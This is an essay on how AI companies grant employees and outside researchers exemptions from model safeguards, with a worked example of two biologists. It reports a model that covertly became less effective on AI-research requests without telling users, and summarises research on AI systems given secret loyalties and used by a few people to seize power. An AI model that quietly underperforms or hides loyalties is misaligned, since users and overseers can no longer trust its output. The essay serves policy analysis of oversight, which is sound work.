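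A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate safety from competition. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and become less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

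Anthropic's own researchers develop frontier language models, so the company presumably didn't impose the same limit on them. An AI researcher writing as natolambert complained in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic trusts only itself with cutting-edge AI research. He thought it should have created a program giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without these safeguards.

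The limit has a safety reason. If a model can greatly speed up AI research, the developer may not want every customer to use it for that. But the limit also hinders Anthropic's competitors and some of the people who check on Anthropic. A METR employee commented under *Model access for third parties* that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. Someone from Apollo Research confirmed that Apollo had no access to Fable without those classifiers. A third commenter knew of programs for getting cyber safeguards lifted but had never seen one for the limits on AI research.

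Separate rules are probably most clearly unfair to outsiders when the outsiders are evaluating a model's safety. A company can fairly reserve some things for its employees, just as a car maker doesn't have to lend out its prototypes. But AI companies cite outside evaluations as evidence that their models are safe. If outside evaluators face obstacles that the company's own testers don't, the public gets weaker evidence, and the company has some control over how weak it is.

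The conflict of interest requires that somebody other than the person who benefits make the decision, but a company can still use different procedures for employees and customers. A red-teamer's manager who wants a quick result, for example, shouldn't be the only person who approves her exemption. For outsiders, Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a program run by an independent intermediary, so that a developer can't turn down a researcher just because it dislikes her subject. An independent body could also review a sample of staff approvals without making each one.

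### Permission that leaves no record

A formal application creates a record of who wanted access, why, and who approved it. If a manager tells an employee in a hallway that they can use the helpful-only model, the decision may be right, but nobody can check it a year later. An auditor couldn't count the exemptions, find the ones that should have ended, or see whether the company had refused similar requests from outsiders.

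It's unclear how common this is. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that staff must apply for helpful-only models, which should leave some record. Other companies may keep records they haven't mentioned. The argument is strongest against an informal system, but separate rules can be formal. A company could handle staff exemptions separately and keep better records of them than of customer exemptions.

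The record could be short, listing the employee's name, the model, the safeguards lifted, the reason, the approver and the end date. Charnock and colleagues suggest more than this for outside evaluators: temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the work requires, and a log of who connected and what they did. These controls are no harder to use for staff, and might be easier because the company already runs their accounts.

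Outside access can also be hard for the public to check. In the same discussion, the METR employee wasn't sure how much staff could reveal about METR's access to particular models. Other commenters saw reasons to keep this private, since a published list of who has special access could attract hackers and lead other organisations to ask for the same. Some strongly disagreed, especially about a safeguard that affects how well evaluators can measure AI research. Letting an auditor see the full records in confidence would address the worry about hackers, but evaluators would still need to be free to complain in public when a developer refuses them access.

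### Capabilities that only a few people have

The arguments so far concern employees who might misuse a model against the company's wishes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider misuse by the people in charge. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that taking over a country has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry out decisions, and they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need those people. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that survive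 testing and take effect later, for instance in military robots. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to far better capabilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and use them to gain power step by step.

The third route is the most relevant to exemptions. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup provides some of the same protection as an official who won't carry out an illegal order, and a helpful-only version doesn't. Vetting doesn't work well here either. A chief executive could easily pass a background check and have an excellent reason for access, and the person with the most power over the company also has power over whoever does the vetting.

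Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies write rules against this kind of misuse, apply them to work inside the company and enforce them with technical controls. They also want companies to check models for secret loyalties, and to share their most advanced systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. For helpful-only models, this would mean that even a senior executive needs someone else's approval, that the company logs her use, and that the people who read the logs can report her to somebody she can't dismiss.

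The gap in capability could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development. *Model access for third parties* gives some rough figures, partly drawn from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model would make software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 and 9. Outsiders with a three-month delay would therefore go from about 70% of insiders' speed to roughly a ninth. These numbers are very speculative and, according to the post, probably overstate the gap for most outside work. But it seems right that a fixed delay puts outsiders further behind when progress is faster.

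The coup argument for a single standard faces two good objections. The first is that equal tests would do little about exclusive access. *Model access for third parties* lists five causes of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access: models that a company never releases, delays before release, safeguards, cost, and insiders' ability to train a model further for their own tasks. A fair test for exemptions addresses only the safeguards. If a company kept its best model to itself, outsiders could pass every test and still not get it.

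The other objection is that wider access creates more opportunities for ordinary misuse. Giving helpful-only models to a hundred independent organisations would make a coup by one company's leaders harder, but it would also give a terrorist many more places to look for a weak point. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent parties to have the capabilities, which is far narrower than giving them to every applicant. A few well-protected evaluators and public bodies might be enough to keep a company's leaders in check.

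Separating employees from outsiders may also be the wrong way to guard against this danger. According to a reply to the post on model access, a leading company might restrict its best model to a shrinking group of its own staff, possibly in secret. Most employees would then have no more access than METR. The company could treat ordinary staff and outside researchers equally in every sense while its leaders used a better model than either group had. So the coup argument supports strict rules for internal use, whatever rules outsiders face, with the strictest rules for the company's leaders.

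### Cost, confidentiality and the law

A single standard need not be expensive for a leading AI company. If it has 2,000 exempt employees and spends two hours a year reviewing each one, the total is 4,000 hours, or about two full-time reviewers. Delays could cost much more than the reviewers' pay, but standing approval by role would avoid most of them. Outsiders can be more expensive to review per person, because the company has to learn about an unfamiliar organisation and often negotiate terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a dedicated contact person to reduce this cost.

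Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A red-teamer's application might mention an unreleased model or a weakness in a classifier, and the company wouldn't want reviewers of customer applications to see it, let alone an outside body. Evaluators who work for several developers could also reveal one company's secrets to another, even by accident. But the company could publish its criteria for staff and report the most sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as IAPS proposes for signs of insider threat.

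The company could also argue that the law already holds employees to account. Contracts and criminal law bind outside researchers too, but in many countries an employer is also liable for harm that staff cause in the course of their work, which gives the company a financial reason to supervise them. The difference in legal accountability is fairly modest. Legal accountability also depends on evidence, so a company that relies on the law to deter its staff has more reason to log what they do.

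### Two biologists with the same task

A biologist at an AI company and another at a university both want to spend six weeks asking the company's strongest model the same 200 virology questions, without biological classifiers. They want to find out whether the model can help a trained scientist interpret failed experiments. The questions are legitimate but close enough to dangerous subjects that the classifiers would block many of them.

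If the company were Anthropic, the university biologist couldn't do this with an ordinary account. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that virology requests still fall back to Opus 5, so she'd partly be measuring a different model. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record every fallback, so she could at least exclude those answers. She might get access through the Life Sciences Verification Program if Anthropic invited her. Anthropic hasn't published what its own biologist would have to do to get access.

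The company could handle the two requests in three ways.

| | Identical procedure | Common criteria, separate administration | Fully separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff biologist | Fills in the customer form and joins the queue | Applies internally, using evidence the company already has | Follows an internal rule |
| University biologist | Fills in the same form and joins the same queue | Applies to the outside program, with evidence from her university | Follows the outside program's rule or waits for an invitation |
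| Limits on the task | The same | The same | May differ |
| What an auditor can compare | The steps each completed | The strength of the evidence for each | Only whether each met her own rule |

If both applicants followed the same procedure, the company's questions about an applicant's organisation would be useful for the university but pointless for the company itself. A two-week queue would delay both applicants, and the employee might miss the period when her results could still affect the release. But employees who had to wait would press the company to make the queue faster, which would also help outside researchers. Reviewers might still go easier on a colleague, even though the steps are the same.

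Under common criteria, the company would set the same requirements for anyone who wants to use the model without classifiers. For this task, both biologists might have to prove their identity and show that their questions need an unrestricted model. Both would use a secure device, keep to virology, lose access after six weeks and have their logs reviewed by someone other than the approver. The employee could rely on her personnel file and company laptop, and on a standing approval if her role already covered the work. The university biologist could provide references and her biosafety committee's approval, and work on a system that the company hosts. Anthropic's August practices for cyber tests are already somewhat similar, since the same precautions apply to staff and outside evaluators who run their own tests.

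The company might accept weaker evidence from its own staff and call it equivalent. To test for this, an auditor could take, for instance, 40 approved applications from each group, remove the names and employers, and ask a new reviewer to decide them again. If the reviewer rejected 12 of the staff applications and only four of the outside ones, the company would need to explain the difference. The test wouldn't be perfect, because the reviewer could still tell where some applications came from, but it would be better than relying on the company's word.

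Fully separate rules would be the easiest to run. The staff biologist could start the same day if her manager agreed, and the company could keep everything about her work secret. The rules for staff might be stricter than those for the university biologist, with constant monitoring and a second approver, or they might require almost nothing. The university biologist would have no way to find out. If the company rejected her, she couldn't argue that it had approved an employee with a weaker case, because there would be no common standard for comparing them.

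A company could apply the same criteria to employees and outside researchers but administer them separately. This would preserve most of the benefits of separate rules, because employees could still work quickly and the company could still protect its secrets. Outside researchers would know what they had to prove. The company would mainly give up the freedom to exempt its own staff for reasons it wouldn't accept from anyone else. For work that can't wait or that no outsider does, such as testing a model in its first hours, it could write a narrow exception and record each use. Qualified outside researchers might still not get access, because the company might have too few reviewers or decide not to share an unreleased model. But it would have to give them that reason, so they would know that their applications weren't the problem.
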